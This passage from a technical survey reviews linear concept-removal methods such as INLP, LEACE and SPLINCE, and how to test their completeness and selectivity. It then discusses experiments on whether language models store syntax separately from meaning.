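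How strong the probe should be depends on what follows the ablated layer. Harding's criterion requires probes that could plausibly substitute for the later layers. Before a linear output layer, a linear probe is enough, provided it receives the vectors after any normalisation. Earlier in the network, where many nonlinear layers follow, the test should also include nonlinear probes. When a removal fails the test, the researcher should report the remaining probe accuracy with the drop in performance, as Jiang does, because a drop of 0.97 should be interpreted differently when the new probe scores 52% than when it scores 86%.

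## Checking what else was removed

A projection can remove its target completely and also remove other information. If the network then fails at its task, the task may depend on the target or only on other information that was lost with it. This extra loss has two main causes. The directions of two properties can overlap in the vector space, even if the properties are unrelated in the data. Properties can also be correlated in the data, so that a probe trained on one learns the other as well. Choosing better sentences for the data can reduce the correlation, but it can't change the directions in the network.

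### Overlapping directions

Suppose a researcher wants to remove property B and keep property A. B contributes to the representation along a unit vector v and A along a unit vector u, and the cosine between them is ρ. Projecting out v turns u into u − ρv, which has a squared length of 1 − ρ². The fraction of u's squared length that remains is 0.75 at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.19 at ρ = 0.9.

An oblique projection can avoid this loss. In the earlier example, x = (z + n, n), the property z lies along (1, 0) and the noise n along (1, 1), so their cosine is about 0.71. Mean projection leaves (0, n), which halves the squared length of n's contribution, as the formula predicts. LEACE, which is an oblique projection, leaves (n, n), so n's contribution is unchanged. But LEACE also maps (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long.

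Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that some lengthening is unavoidable. Let P be a linear map that leaves u unchanged and sends v to zero. We can write u as ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s has length one and is orthogonal to v. Since P deletes the part along v,

u = Pu = √(1 − ρ²) Ps,

so Ps = u/√(1 − ρ²). The map therefore stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.29 at ρ = 0.9. Anything else the representation holds along s, including noise, grows by the same factor. At ρ = 1 or ρ = −1, both properties lie on the same line, and no linear map can delete one and keep the other.

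Some overlap between features is inevitable when a network represents more of them than it has coordinates, which is called superposition. Samanta and colleagues studied superposition in a small autoencoder that compressed 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. Each feature was present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The researchers gave features A and B exactly opposite directions. The two occurred independently, so correlation in the data could not explain any damage to A from removing B.

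The table gives averages over 30 such networks. Detection of B is the probability that the network's output for B is higher on an input with B than on one without it, counting ties as half.

| Edit | Detection of B (chance = 0.5) | Squared error on A | Average squared error on all features except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Projecting out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
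| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Training B's output to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

LEACE more than doubled the error on A. Always answering 0 for A would give an error of about 0.041, so nothing useful about A was left. More than half of the added error fell on the 14 other features, which had to share the same four numbers. Samanta and colleagues stress that this does not contradict the theorem behind LEACE, which guarantees nothing about A.

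Training the output for B to stay near zero did not affect A, because it left the compressed representation unchanged. But that representation still contained information about B. When the researchers restored a single number, the constant added to B's output, detection of B rose again to 0.820.

In 1,200 further training runs, the network learned its own directions and sometimes made those for A and B nearly opposite (a cosine below −0.9). This happened in 5% of runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 48% when they never occurred together. The second condition also made each feature slightly rarer, which may account for some of the difference. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, so these results don't show how often language models store properties this way.

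### Correlated properties

A probe can pick up a second property even when it has no need of it. Let each representation be (c, t), where the sign of c gives the concept to be removed and the sign of t gives the answer to the network's task. Take four items:

- (1, 1) and (3, −1), which have the concept
- (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), which do not

The first coordinate alone identifies the concept perfectly. A probe with weights (1, 0) puts the closest items at a distance of 1 from its boundary, while the weights (1, 1)/√2 put all four items at a distance of 1.41. A support vector machine maximizes the distance to the closest items, so it learns the second set of weights. It then gives the task coordinate as much weight as the concept coordinate, with no gain in accuracy.

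Projecting out this direction turns (c, t) into ((c − t)/2, (t − c)/2). A task classifier that reads only the second coordinate was unaffected by the concept before the projection, but its input now depends on c as much as on t. For example, an item at (3, 1) moves to (1, −1), which reverses the classifier's prediction.

The concept and the task are uncorrelated across the four items, so balancing the labels would not have prevented the error. The support vector machine tilts towards the task because the two labels agree only for the two items closest to the boundary of the (1, 0) probe. Using the difference in class means instead would have prevented the error, since it is (4, 0) here, but it also points partly towards the task when the labels are correlated.

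Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove the general result in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under assumptions that favour the probe. The concept and the task occupy separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates predict it perfectly. Even so, a maximum-margin probe will use the task's coordinates if they also separate the items nearest the boundary by concept. The first round of INLP then damages the task's features, and later rounds cannot repair them. Each round can only shorten the vectors, so enough rounds can delete everything in them.

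To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues needed networks that did not use the concept. They trained these "clean" classifiers by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on data in which the concept never varied, so the network had no reason to learn to use it. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". The other two tasks used tweets. In one, the classifier detected whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. In the other, it judged the tweet's sentiment, and the concept was the author's race.

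They then froze each classifier and ran INLP to remove the concept, on datasets where the concept and task labels agreed for 50% (no correlation) to 100% of items. Removing only the concept should have had no effect. But on the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation above zero, and on the tweets it fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers depended on negation, gender and race.

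On the contradiction task, the same procedure did not reduce accuracy to chance when the labels were uncorrelated, so the correlation mattered there, not just the number of rounds. In an artificial dataset, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, but it fell faster when the correlation was higher.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. In Kumar and colleagues' artificial task, the classifier detected number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length. When the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, task accuracy began to drop in a round where changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal. INLP had mixed the two properties, as in the four-item example.

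R-LACE and LEACE have this problem too. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a clean BERT model on the contradiction task. The concept they removed was whether the second sentence ended in "!!". INLP, R-LACE and LEACE all reduced task accuracy, and the reduction was larger when the concept and the task label were more strongly correlated. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it has the same weakness as the difference in class means.

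Correlation between the concept and the task also complicates the refit test, because a new probe can predict the concept from the task's features. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the two labels agree for 80% of items, the new probe can still reach about 80% accuracy after a perfect removal. The refit test therefore needs a sample in which the concept and the task label are independent.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

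Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) replied to this criticism in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They argued that earlier critics had tested only linear removals, and had asked whether a model could be retrained to use a property rather than whether an existing model already used it. The second point is only partly fair to Kumar and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models for each task but kept the classifier frozen during their main removal experiments.

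Canby and colleagues also compared removal with counterfactual interventions, which replace one value of a property with another, such as singular with plural. To score both, they trained validation probes on separate data. Each probe outputs a probability for each value of a property, and the scores compare these probabilities using the total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

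**Completeness** measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property. After a perfect removal, the probe should give each of the k possible values the same probability, 1/k. If P is its actual output and U is this uniform distribution,

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] δ(P, U).

For a counterfactual intervention, the goal is a probability of 1 for the new value, and completeness is 1 minus the distance from that goal.

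**Selectivity** measures how little an intervention changes another property. It compares the probe's output for that property before the edit, Q, with its output afterwards, Q′:

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q, Q′)/m,

where m is the largest distance from Q that any output could have. With several other properties, the score is the average over all of them.

For example, suppose that a probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after an edit meant to remove grammatical number. The distance from an even split is 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose the edit also changes the probabilities for another property from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability. Here it is 0.32. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low reliability, because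 its completeness is low.

Their experiment used BERT and sentences from Wikipedia in which the model had to choose a verb form, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was the number of the subject, "boy". The interventions were supposed to leave intact the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", which should not affect the verb. They trained the validation probes on a sample in which the two numbers were independent, so that neither probe would learn the other's property. They did not balance the training data for the intervention probes in this way, because researchers often cannot balance their data.

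The table shows results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Moves the vector across the boundaries of INLP's linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Shifts every coordinate slightly to change a nonlinear probe's answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

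Two other methods based on nonlinear probes had selectivities of 0.39 and 0.37. With every method, stronger settings generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious problems affect removal and not counterfactual interventions. However, removal scored badly on completeness, whereas Kumar and colleagues had mainly criticised its selectivity, on which INLP and R-LACE scored best. The experiment was also not a severe test of Kumar and colleagues' argument, because the published counts give a correlation of only about 0.17 between the two numbers in the test sentences, so the intervention probes were unlikely to confuse them.

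The low completeness scores are also hard to interpret, because the validation probes were not trained on edited vectors. Some information about the subject's number probably survived in a form that a nonlinear validation probe could use. But a probe can also make a confident prediction from an unfamiliar vector that contains no relevant information. About 70% of the subjects were singular, so even a probe that sensibly fell back on this rate after a perfect removal would give a completeness of only 0.60. Canby and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the training vectors and the edited ones. They attribute it to the idea of a vector that encodes no grammatical number, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. A refit test would have shown how much information was left.

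### Fixed and newly trained probes

There is less reason to use a newly trained probe when checking what else was damaged. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, which introduced SPLINCE, considers two projections that delete the same directions but move the data onto different lines or planes, as mean projection and LEACE do. It proves that a linear classifier trained from scratch on the ablated vectors, without any penalty on large weights, will make the same predictions in both cases. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of vectors, so the new classifier can compensate for the difference.

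In the earlier example, mean projection leaves (0, n) and LEACE leaves (n, n), so a new probe can recover n from either result. But a later layer that reads n from the first coordinate still works after LEACE, while after mean projection it receives only zeros.

The later layers stay frozen in an ablation, so a new probe trained on the ablated vectors can miss damage that matters to the network. A fixed probe, trained on intact vectors, is more sensitive to this damage, so it is useful for testing selectivity. However, its accuracy can also fall when the information has only moved to a direction that the later layers can use. Running both probes helps to separate these cases. If both fail, the projection has probably deleted the information, but if only the fixed probe fails, the information is still present in a different form.

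### Methods that spare a named property

A researcher who has labels for the property to protect can take that property into account during removal. Joint subspace estimation, a method from Holstege and colleagues, trains one classifier for the concept and another for the task together, and requires their weight vectors to be orthogonal. It removes a direction only if the direction predicts the concept better than chance and better than it predicts the task. It was the only method tested that did not reduce accuracy on the clean BERT model.

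The method assumes that the concept and the task have orthogonal directions, or at least that orthogonal directions can capture most of both. If their directions overlap heavily, the projection must either leave some information about the concept or remove some that the task needs. The method also loses the guarantee that no linear probe can predict the concept afterwards.

SPLINCE keeps that guarantee while preserving the covariance between the representation and the protected label. It cannot do both if the representation's covariances with the concept and with the label point in the same direction, for the same reason that no linear map can separate features with a cosine of 1 or −1.

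*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports a test on the final layer of three Llama language models. The prompts were sentences about people in various professions, and the test measured how strongly the model preferred "he" to "she" as the next word. The aim was to remove stereotypes, such as associating plumbers with men, and keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table shows how many times higher the odds of "he" were for each one-point increase in a profession's factual score. SAL is the orthogonal method that Belrose and colleagues compared with LEACE.

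| Model | Before | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

All three methods largely removed the effect of stereotypes. SAL and LEACE also weakened the effect of the facts, which would have inflated any estimate of how much the models relied on stereotypes. SPLINCE overcorrected in two models, raising the effect of the facts by more than half. An ablation should leave other properties unchanged, though this increase may be welcome when the goal is a less biased model. According to the paper, protecting a label can also distort the representations, and SPLINCE sometimes fails in the middle layers.

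Some damage to other information is avoidable, even without labels for that information. Simai and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of biographies until nonlinear probes predicted it at close to chance. With their autoencoder, a classifier still predicted the person's profession with about 74% accuracy. With Obliviator, accuracy was about 56%, or 61% when Obliviator used the profession labels. The data and labels were the same for both methods, so the correlation between gender and profession cannot explain all of the accuracy lost with Obliviator.

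### Removals that do little harm

In some settings, removing information improves everything the researcher measures. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied document embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts, using summaries of Swiss court cases in German, French and Italian. A summary's nearest neighbour should be the summary of the same case in another language, but it was often the summary of a different case in the same language. With the embedding model E5-large, only 17.5% of the German and Italian summaries had the right nearest neighbour. After they used LEACE to remove language information, 82.6% did.

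The dot product of two embeddings adds up contributions from everything they represent, including subject matter and language. If language contributes the most, it hides the rest. Fan and colleagues found that removal helped more when a single direction accounted for more of the variation in the embeddings (correlation 0.79). In the German and French summaries, this direction separated the languages almost perfectly.

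To look for hidden damage, they also fitted LEACE to remove information about a text's source, using either US congressional bills and newspaper articles or two collections of Supreme Court summaries. They then applied the same projections to unrelated benchmarks, which tested whether two embedding models could find relevant documents and judge the similarity of news texts. Performance did not fall, but it declined strongly when they removed the main directions of variation instead, so the benchmarks could detect damage.

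This is good evidence that removing one or two directions from several hundred can be nearly harmless. But the benchmarks measured general performance on other texts, so they don't show that removal is harmless to everything correlated with the source. Fan and colleagues warn that the projection can change how the embeddings represent subject matter if subject and source are related. Removal also failed to help when the label had dozens of values with only a few articles each, and an earlier study of multilingual search had mixed results with LEACE.

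A rise in similarity after a removal can therefore mean that the removed property had been masking another, but it is not evidence that the removal did no damage.

### Choosing which properties to check

No experiment can test every property that a network might represent, so it is most important to test those whose loss would produce the same result as the loss of the target. In Harding's example, BERT can fail to choose between "wave" and "waves" because it has lost either the number of the nouns or the information about which noun is the subject. A test of selectivity for this experiment should therefore include the identity of the subject. Canby and colleagues checked the number of the noun before the gap, which is also useful, but a perfect score on that test would not rule out the loss of the subject's identity.

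The list should also include properties that correlate with the target in the sample, which can be identified from the labels before anything is removed. For part of speech, these might include word frequency, word length and position in the sentence. As the four-item example shows, a low overall correlation does not guarantee that a property is unaffected, so the removed direction should be tested too. Holstege and colleagues check whether this direction predicts another property better than it predicts the target, which would mean the removal is aimed at the wrong property.

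Overlap needs a separate check, because directions can overlap even when the properties are independent in the data. A researcher can estimate each candidate property's direction as a difference in class means, using samples in which the other properties are balanced, and calculate its cosine ρ with the removed direction. After a single orthogonal projection, a share 1 − ρ² of the candidate direction's squared length remains. Properties that never occur together need particular attention, because the autoencoder often gave them opposite directions.

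A probe can be accurate on the whole sample even if it mixes the target concept with a correlated feature. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking its accuracy on items that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. Their spuriousness score is |1 − a/a*|, where a is the probe's accuracy on these items and a* is the accuracy of a clean classifier, which doesn't rely on the correlated feature. If a is 60% and a* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

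They also recommend running the whole ablation on a clean network, one trained on data in which the target property never varies. This test requires no list of other properties to check. If the removal lowers the clean network's accuracy, it must have damaged something besides the target, provided that the network doesn't use the target. The test is practical for a small classifier but not for a large pretrained language model, because almost every property of interest varies in its training data. For a large model, measuring prediction error on ordinary text can reveal unanticipated damage, though it can't identify what was damaged.

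## What happens when syntax or meaning is removed

Acevedo and colleagues used projection removal to test whether a language model stores a sentence's structure separately from its meaning. If it does, removing one should leave the other intact. They removed either syntactic centroids (averages over sentences with the same part-of-speech template) or semantic centroids (averages over six translations) from DeepSeek-V3's vectors. They measured the effect with neighbour ranks and with probes, which gave conflicting results on whether removing syntax damages meaning.

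### Changes in similarity

Before removing anything, Acevedo and colleagues measured the similarity between the original sentences and their syntax twins. It was above 0.7 at every layer when they joined the vectors of the last six tokens. It was lower, but still above 0.4, when they averaged the tokens, which discards word order. The similarity between originals and paraphrases was low in the early layers and highest in the middle ones. Averaging raised this similarity, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order.

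Removing the syntactic centroids lowered the similarity between originals and twins, and removing the semantic centroids lowered the similarity between originals and paraphrases. Neither similarity disappeared.

Removing semantic centroids left the similarity between originals and twins almost unchanged. Removing syntactic centroids, however, clearly lowered the similarity between originals and paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, though by less than removing semantic centroids did. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, showed the same pattern.

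The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Only the originals had translations, so both sentences in a pair lost their component along the original's semantic centroid. For example, "A clever fox hid behind a bush" lost a direction built from translations of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and kept most of its own meaning. Losing the same direction may also have made the two sets slightly more alike. The probes are a cleaner test.

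### Changes in probe performance

The syntax probe was a linear classifier that predicted which of 96 templates a sentence followed. Acevedo and colleagues trained it on the intact twins and tested it on the originals, before and after removal. To test meaning, they ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine similarity to each original and measured recall at 3, which is how often the correct paraphrase was in the top three. The table gives the result at the best layer for each condition.

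| Centroid removed | Syntax accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma3-12B | Paraphrase recall, DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Semantic | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Syntactic | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Another sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
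| Another template's syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Syntax accuracy did not change after semantic removal, which is good evidence that the removal does little harm to syntax, because each original sentence lost its own semantic centroid and a fixed probe is sensitive to damage. But the removal left much of the meaning in place. In DeepSeek-V3, the right paraphrase was still among the top three for 66% of sentences, so much of what identifies a sentence's content lies outside its semantic centroid. The result therefore shows only that syntax survives the loss of one semantic direction.

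The fall in syntax accuracy from 0.85 to 0.10 has a different problem. The syntactic centroids were correctly computed from the probe's training sentences, but the test sentence's correct template determined which one was removed. A simpler classifier might pick the template whose centroid has the largest dot product with the sentence's representation. After the removal, the dot product with the correct centroid is exactly 0, so this classifier could be right only if the other 95 dot products were all negative, however much other information about syntax remained. Acevedo and colleagues used logistic regression, whose weights differ from the centroids, so their probe would not necessarily fail this way. Still, part of the fall probably comes from using the correct answer to choose the direction.

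The removal leaves a new clue to the template, because each ablated sentence has no component along its own template's centroid but usually has some along the others. A nonlinear probe could identify the template from the missing component. Acevedo and colleagues did not refit their probe, so its low accuracy doesn't show that syntax was gone. A stricter test would remove the same directions, such as all the differences between template means, from every sentence and then train a new probe.

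### Why the two measures of meaning disagree

Removing syntax harms the similarity of meaning as measured by neighbour ranks but improves it as measured by recall, which rose by 5 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3, 1 in Qwen2-7B and 9 in Gemma3-12B. Each figure comes from a single run. With about 1,600 sentences, the sampling error on a recall of 0.85 is about 1 percentage point, so the rise in Qwen2-7B could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the other two.

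Recall compares a sentence directly with its own paraphrase, while the rank measure compares only the neighbourhoods in the two sets. Sentences can be neighbours because they have similar structure.

A made-up example shows that both results can be correct. It has 1,000 sentences, half active and half passive, and each has a paraphrase in the other voice. Every sentence and paraphrase is represented by a vector whose first coordinate is 1 for active and −1 for passive. Each meaning also has its own coordinate, which is 1 for the sentence and paraphrase with that meaning and 0 for all others.

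An active sentence has a dot product of −1 + 1 = 0 with its passive paraphrase, but 1 with each of the 500 active paraphrases, which have other meanings. The right paraphrase is therefore never in the top three, and recall is 0. But the neighbourhoods are fairly similar. Sentences that share a voice still share one after paraphrasing, so each sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals is one of its 500 nearest among the paraphrases, at an average rank of about 250, which gives a similarity of about 0.5.

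Removing the first coordinate from the originals leaves each one with a dot product of 1 with its own paraphrase and 0 with the rest, so recall rises to 100%. All the originals are now equally far apart, so their ranks are random and the similarity falls to 0. The removal doesn't change the meaning coordinates. The rank measure fell because the similarity between the two sets had come from syntax.

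Something like this could have happened in the real experiment, because the paraphrases were meant to differ in structure and some switch between active and passive voice. It would also fit Fan and colleagues' finding that removing information about the language of court summaries improved the matching of those summaries. But nobody has tested whether it explains the disagreement, and there are at least three other possible explanations.

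Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that meaning depends on, such as the position of each noun relative to the verb. Recall could easily stay high despite this loss. A vector that encodes only a dog, a cat and chasing is enough to pick the right paraphrase of "The dog chased the cat" from a list of unrelated sentences. Adding "The dog was chased by the cat" to the list would show whether the vector still encodes who chased whom.

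Shared noise could also explain the effect. Removing the same direction from originals with the same template adds shared noise to their vectors. If the paraphrases' vectors are left unchanged, the neighbourhoods will match less well even if the meaning is intact. Acevedo and colleagues describe using centring to reduce this noise in the recall test, but don't describe using it in the rank comparisons.

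Recall could also have fallen at some middle layers while rising at the best layer. The table gives only the best layer in each condition, and rank similarity fell most in the middle of the network.

Running both measures at every layer on the same centred vectors would remove the last two differences. Comparing neighbourhoods only among sentences that share a template would test the first explanation, because the template could no longer determine which sentences are neighbours. This would require more sentences per template.

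### Removing the wrong centroid

As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed centroids that belonged to other sentences or templates. For paraphrases, removing the wrong centroid lowered similarity less than removing the right one, for both semantic and syntactic centroids. The effects described above therefore depend at least partly on which centroid is removed.

For syntax twins, the control worked at every layer when the token vectors were averaged. When the vectors were joined, it worked only in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, removing the wrong template's centroid also had a strong effect, and Acevedo and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

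Overlap between templates may contribute to the effect. Two of the example templates both end in preposition, determiner, noun, as in "at an inn" and "within the system", so the wrong centroid can contain part of the right syntax. All uncentred centroids also contain the average of the whole dataset, so removing any of them would remove much of that average. These factors would explain why the middle layers stand out only if the overlap or the common average is larger there. Repeating the control with centred vectors would test the role of the common average. Until someone explains the effect, the fall in syntactic similarity at those layers is weak evidence that the removal was specific to the right template.

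The control for the syntax probe is too lenient in one respect. It removes another template's centroid, which mainly weakens a wrong answer, whereas removing the correct template's centroid weakens the right one. The large gap between 0.10 and 0.81 is therefore partly due to how the directions were assigned.

### How much of a vector the centroids explain

Acevedo and colleagues also subtracted the average of all sentences from each sentence vector and calculated the share of its squared length that lies along its syntactic and semantic centroids. Together, the two centroids accounted for at most about 40%, with the maximum in the middle layers. The syntactic share was larger in the early layers and when the tokens were joined, while the semantic share was larger in the middle layers and when the tokens were averaged.

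The remaining 60% or more may still be related to language. Acevedo and colleagues think averages probably capture only part of syntax and meaning, and the paraphrase recall of 0.66 that remains after removal supports this. They add that the vectors may hold much non-linguistic information. Squared length is also a poor guide to importance, since a later layer can depend heavily on a short component.

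The centred syntactic and semantic centroids of a sentence had an average cosine of 0.1. At that value, projecting out one leaves 99% of the other's squared length. This overlap seems too small to explain why removing syntax lowered the similarity of paraphrases, unless the uncentred centroids overlapped much more.

In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from very early in training, the syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length, and the semantic share grew later. This fits the view that a model can learn about sentence patterns before it learns much about meaning, but it doesn't show that the two remain separate afterwards.

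### Whether the centroids represent syntax and meaning

A result for part-of-speech templates may not extend to every part of syntax, because a template lists only word classes, whereas syntax also covers how words combine into phrases. Word classes may be easier for language models. In *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, a regression predicted accuracy scores 0.18 higher for part of speech and other lexical properties than for hierarchical structure. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested probes that reconstruct syntactic trees. They scored the probes separately on each type of grammatical relation and found important differences.

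Templates can also carry meaning. Acevedo and colleagues give four sentences with the same template as "We must carefully observe the rules": "We can barely see the stars", "You could neatly arrange the items", "We should fairly distribute the tasks" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". Their topics differ, but in each one someone does or perceives something in a certain way, and most describe a deliberate action. Averaging cannot cancel what the sentences share, so the syntactic centroid may contain this abstract meaning. Removing it could then make paraphrases less similar even if syntax and meaning were not linked inside the model.

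The semantic centroid has the opposite problem, since translations often preserve tense, number and who does what. A model may represent some of this grammar the same way across languages. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish English sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe also worked to some extent in six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese, and usually did better there than the model's sentence probabilities. Still, removing the semantic centroids did not lower template accuracy, so they probably contain little information about English word order.

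Paraphrase recall may also partly reflect shared vocabulary rather than the meaning of the whole sentence, because Acevedo and colleagues kept paraphrases with a word overlap of up to 0.65.

### Other tests of separability

In an earlier use of averaging to isolate syntax, *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021) generated sentences with the same syntax as a given one and averaged their activations in GPT-2, an early large language model. A linear model could predict part of speech and the depth of the syntactic tree from the averages, but not word frequency, word embeddings or the semantic category of a word. It could predict all of these from the full activations. This is a useful check for leftover word meaning, but it would not detect an abstract meaning shared by all sentences with the same syntax.

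Caucheteux and colleagues used the averages to predict brain scans of 345 people listening to stories. They concluded that syntax and meaning share a distributed set of brain areas instead of occupying separate modules. However, they defined semantic representations as whatever remained after accounting for syntax, so their method assumed that syntax and meaning are separate within GPT-2 and could not test whether they are.

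Another early study suggested that syntax takes up little of the representation space. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, projected vectors from BERT and the older language model ELMo onto small numbers of dimensions and trained nonlinear probes on the result. Ten or fewer dimensions were enough to predict part of speech, or the type of grammatical relation between two words, to within 5 percentage points of the best accuracy. Predicting which words were related took up to 21 dimensions. A small subspace would be convenient to remove, but the experiment shows only that it is sufficient for a probe, and other dimensions may hold copies of the same information.

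Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched directly for separate subspaces. They trained a linear map to sort the coordinates of GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models into a syntactic block, a semantic block and a remainder. Training pulled each sentence towards a sentence with the same structure in the syntactic block, and towards a paraphrase in the semantic block. They then measured how often each block retrieved the right kind of match for new sentences.

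Their scores are the intended block's accuracy minus the other block's, divided by the intended block's accuracy. A score of 0 means no separation, and 1 means the other block never succeeds. The table shows their main results for a single nearest neighbour.

| Type of map | Advantage of the syntactic block for structure | Advantage of the semantic block for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning individual units to blocks | 0.33 | 0.16 |
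| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Any invertible linear map, within limits | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Individual units mix syntax and meaning, but a rotation largely separates them into a syntactic block and a semantic block. The rotation keeps these blocks at right angles, so projecting out one would leave the other unchanged. The separation of meaning is incomplete, since the syntactic block still retrieves paraphrases about a third as often as the semantic block does. Shared words may help it do so, as Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often have many words in common. They didn't remove either block while a language model was running, so these results concern how the information is arranged. They ran their shuffled-label controls on image models and small recurrent networks, not on the language models.

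Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese, then tested them on sentences with an unfamiliar structure, such as "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". By switching off some of the weights, they found a subnetwork that translated 91.4% of these sentences correctly. When they used LEACE at every layer of the running network to remove information about where phrases begin and end, accuracy fell to almost zero.

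The networks lost the ability to translate whole sentences but kept most of the meanings of individual words. A linear probe on the same subnetwork could translate every content word correctly in 87.9% of sentences before the removal and 83.8% afterwards. Across all the networks and both kinds of syntactic information removed, the largest fall was from 88.0% to 81.2%. If DeepSeek-V3 behaves similarly, removing syntax could leave paraphrase recall high and still damage the meaning that depends on how words combine.

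Kumon and Yanaka also trained new linear probes to predict the removed labels. In almost every condition, the probes did not label every word correctly in any sentence, and the highest success rate was 9.7%. This is an easy test for the removal to pass, because a probe that labels 80% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get a whole ten-word sentence right only 11% of the time. Accuracy per word would have better shown how much information remained.

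### Autonomy or entanglement

Linguists have long disagreed about how separate syntax and meaning are. In the generative tradition associated with Noam Chomsky, syntax is an autonomous system with its own rules. Functionalist linguists see the two as strongly entangled, and some argue that sentence patterns themselves carry meaning.

Acevedo and colleagues read their results as partial support for the autonomy of syntax. Syntax survived the removal of semantic centroids, while the similarity of meaning fell after the removal of syntactic ones. This asymmetry is expected if syntax can work without meaning but meaning depends on syntax. They suggest that, if further studies confirm it, autonomy might be a universal property of systems that represent language, human or artificial.

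Work on grammaticality supports the same conclusion. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) took the difference between the mean representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. This direction distinguished the two across many kinds of grammatical error, and other properties such as plausibility could not fully explain its success. Wang and colleagues found that their probe was better than sentence probability at detecting bad grammar but worse at detecting implausible meanings. Both studies show that a model can represent whether a sentence is well formed somewhat independently of whether it makes sense, though neither study removed any information from the representations.

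The functionalist view is also consistent with much of this evidence. If a pattern such as "someone should do something carefully" has a meaning of its own, removing its centroid should make paraphrases less similar, as it did. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions whether syntactic probes detect abstract structure or rely on statistical shortcuts. The asymmetry is uncertain too, because it appears in the neighbour ranks but not in the recall scores, which did not fall when syntax was removed.

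The evidence supports the claim that much of the information about templates lies in different directions from much of the information about content, which is a weaker claim than the autonomy of syntax. A stronger test could use syntactic centroids built from sentences of invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". *Derivational Probing* (2025) recommends such sentences because semantic cues may influence syntactic probes. If removing these centroids still made real paraphrases less similar, the meanings of the averaged words could not be the cause. A functionalist could still attribute the effect to the meaning of the syntactic pattern itself.

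## Comparing with random removals and reading a change in behaviour

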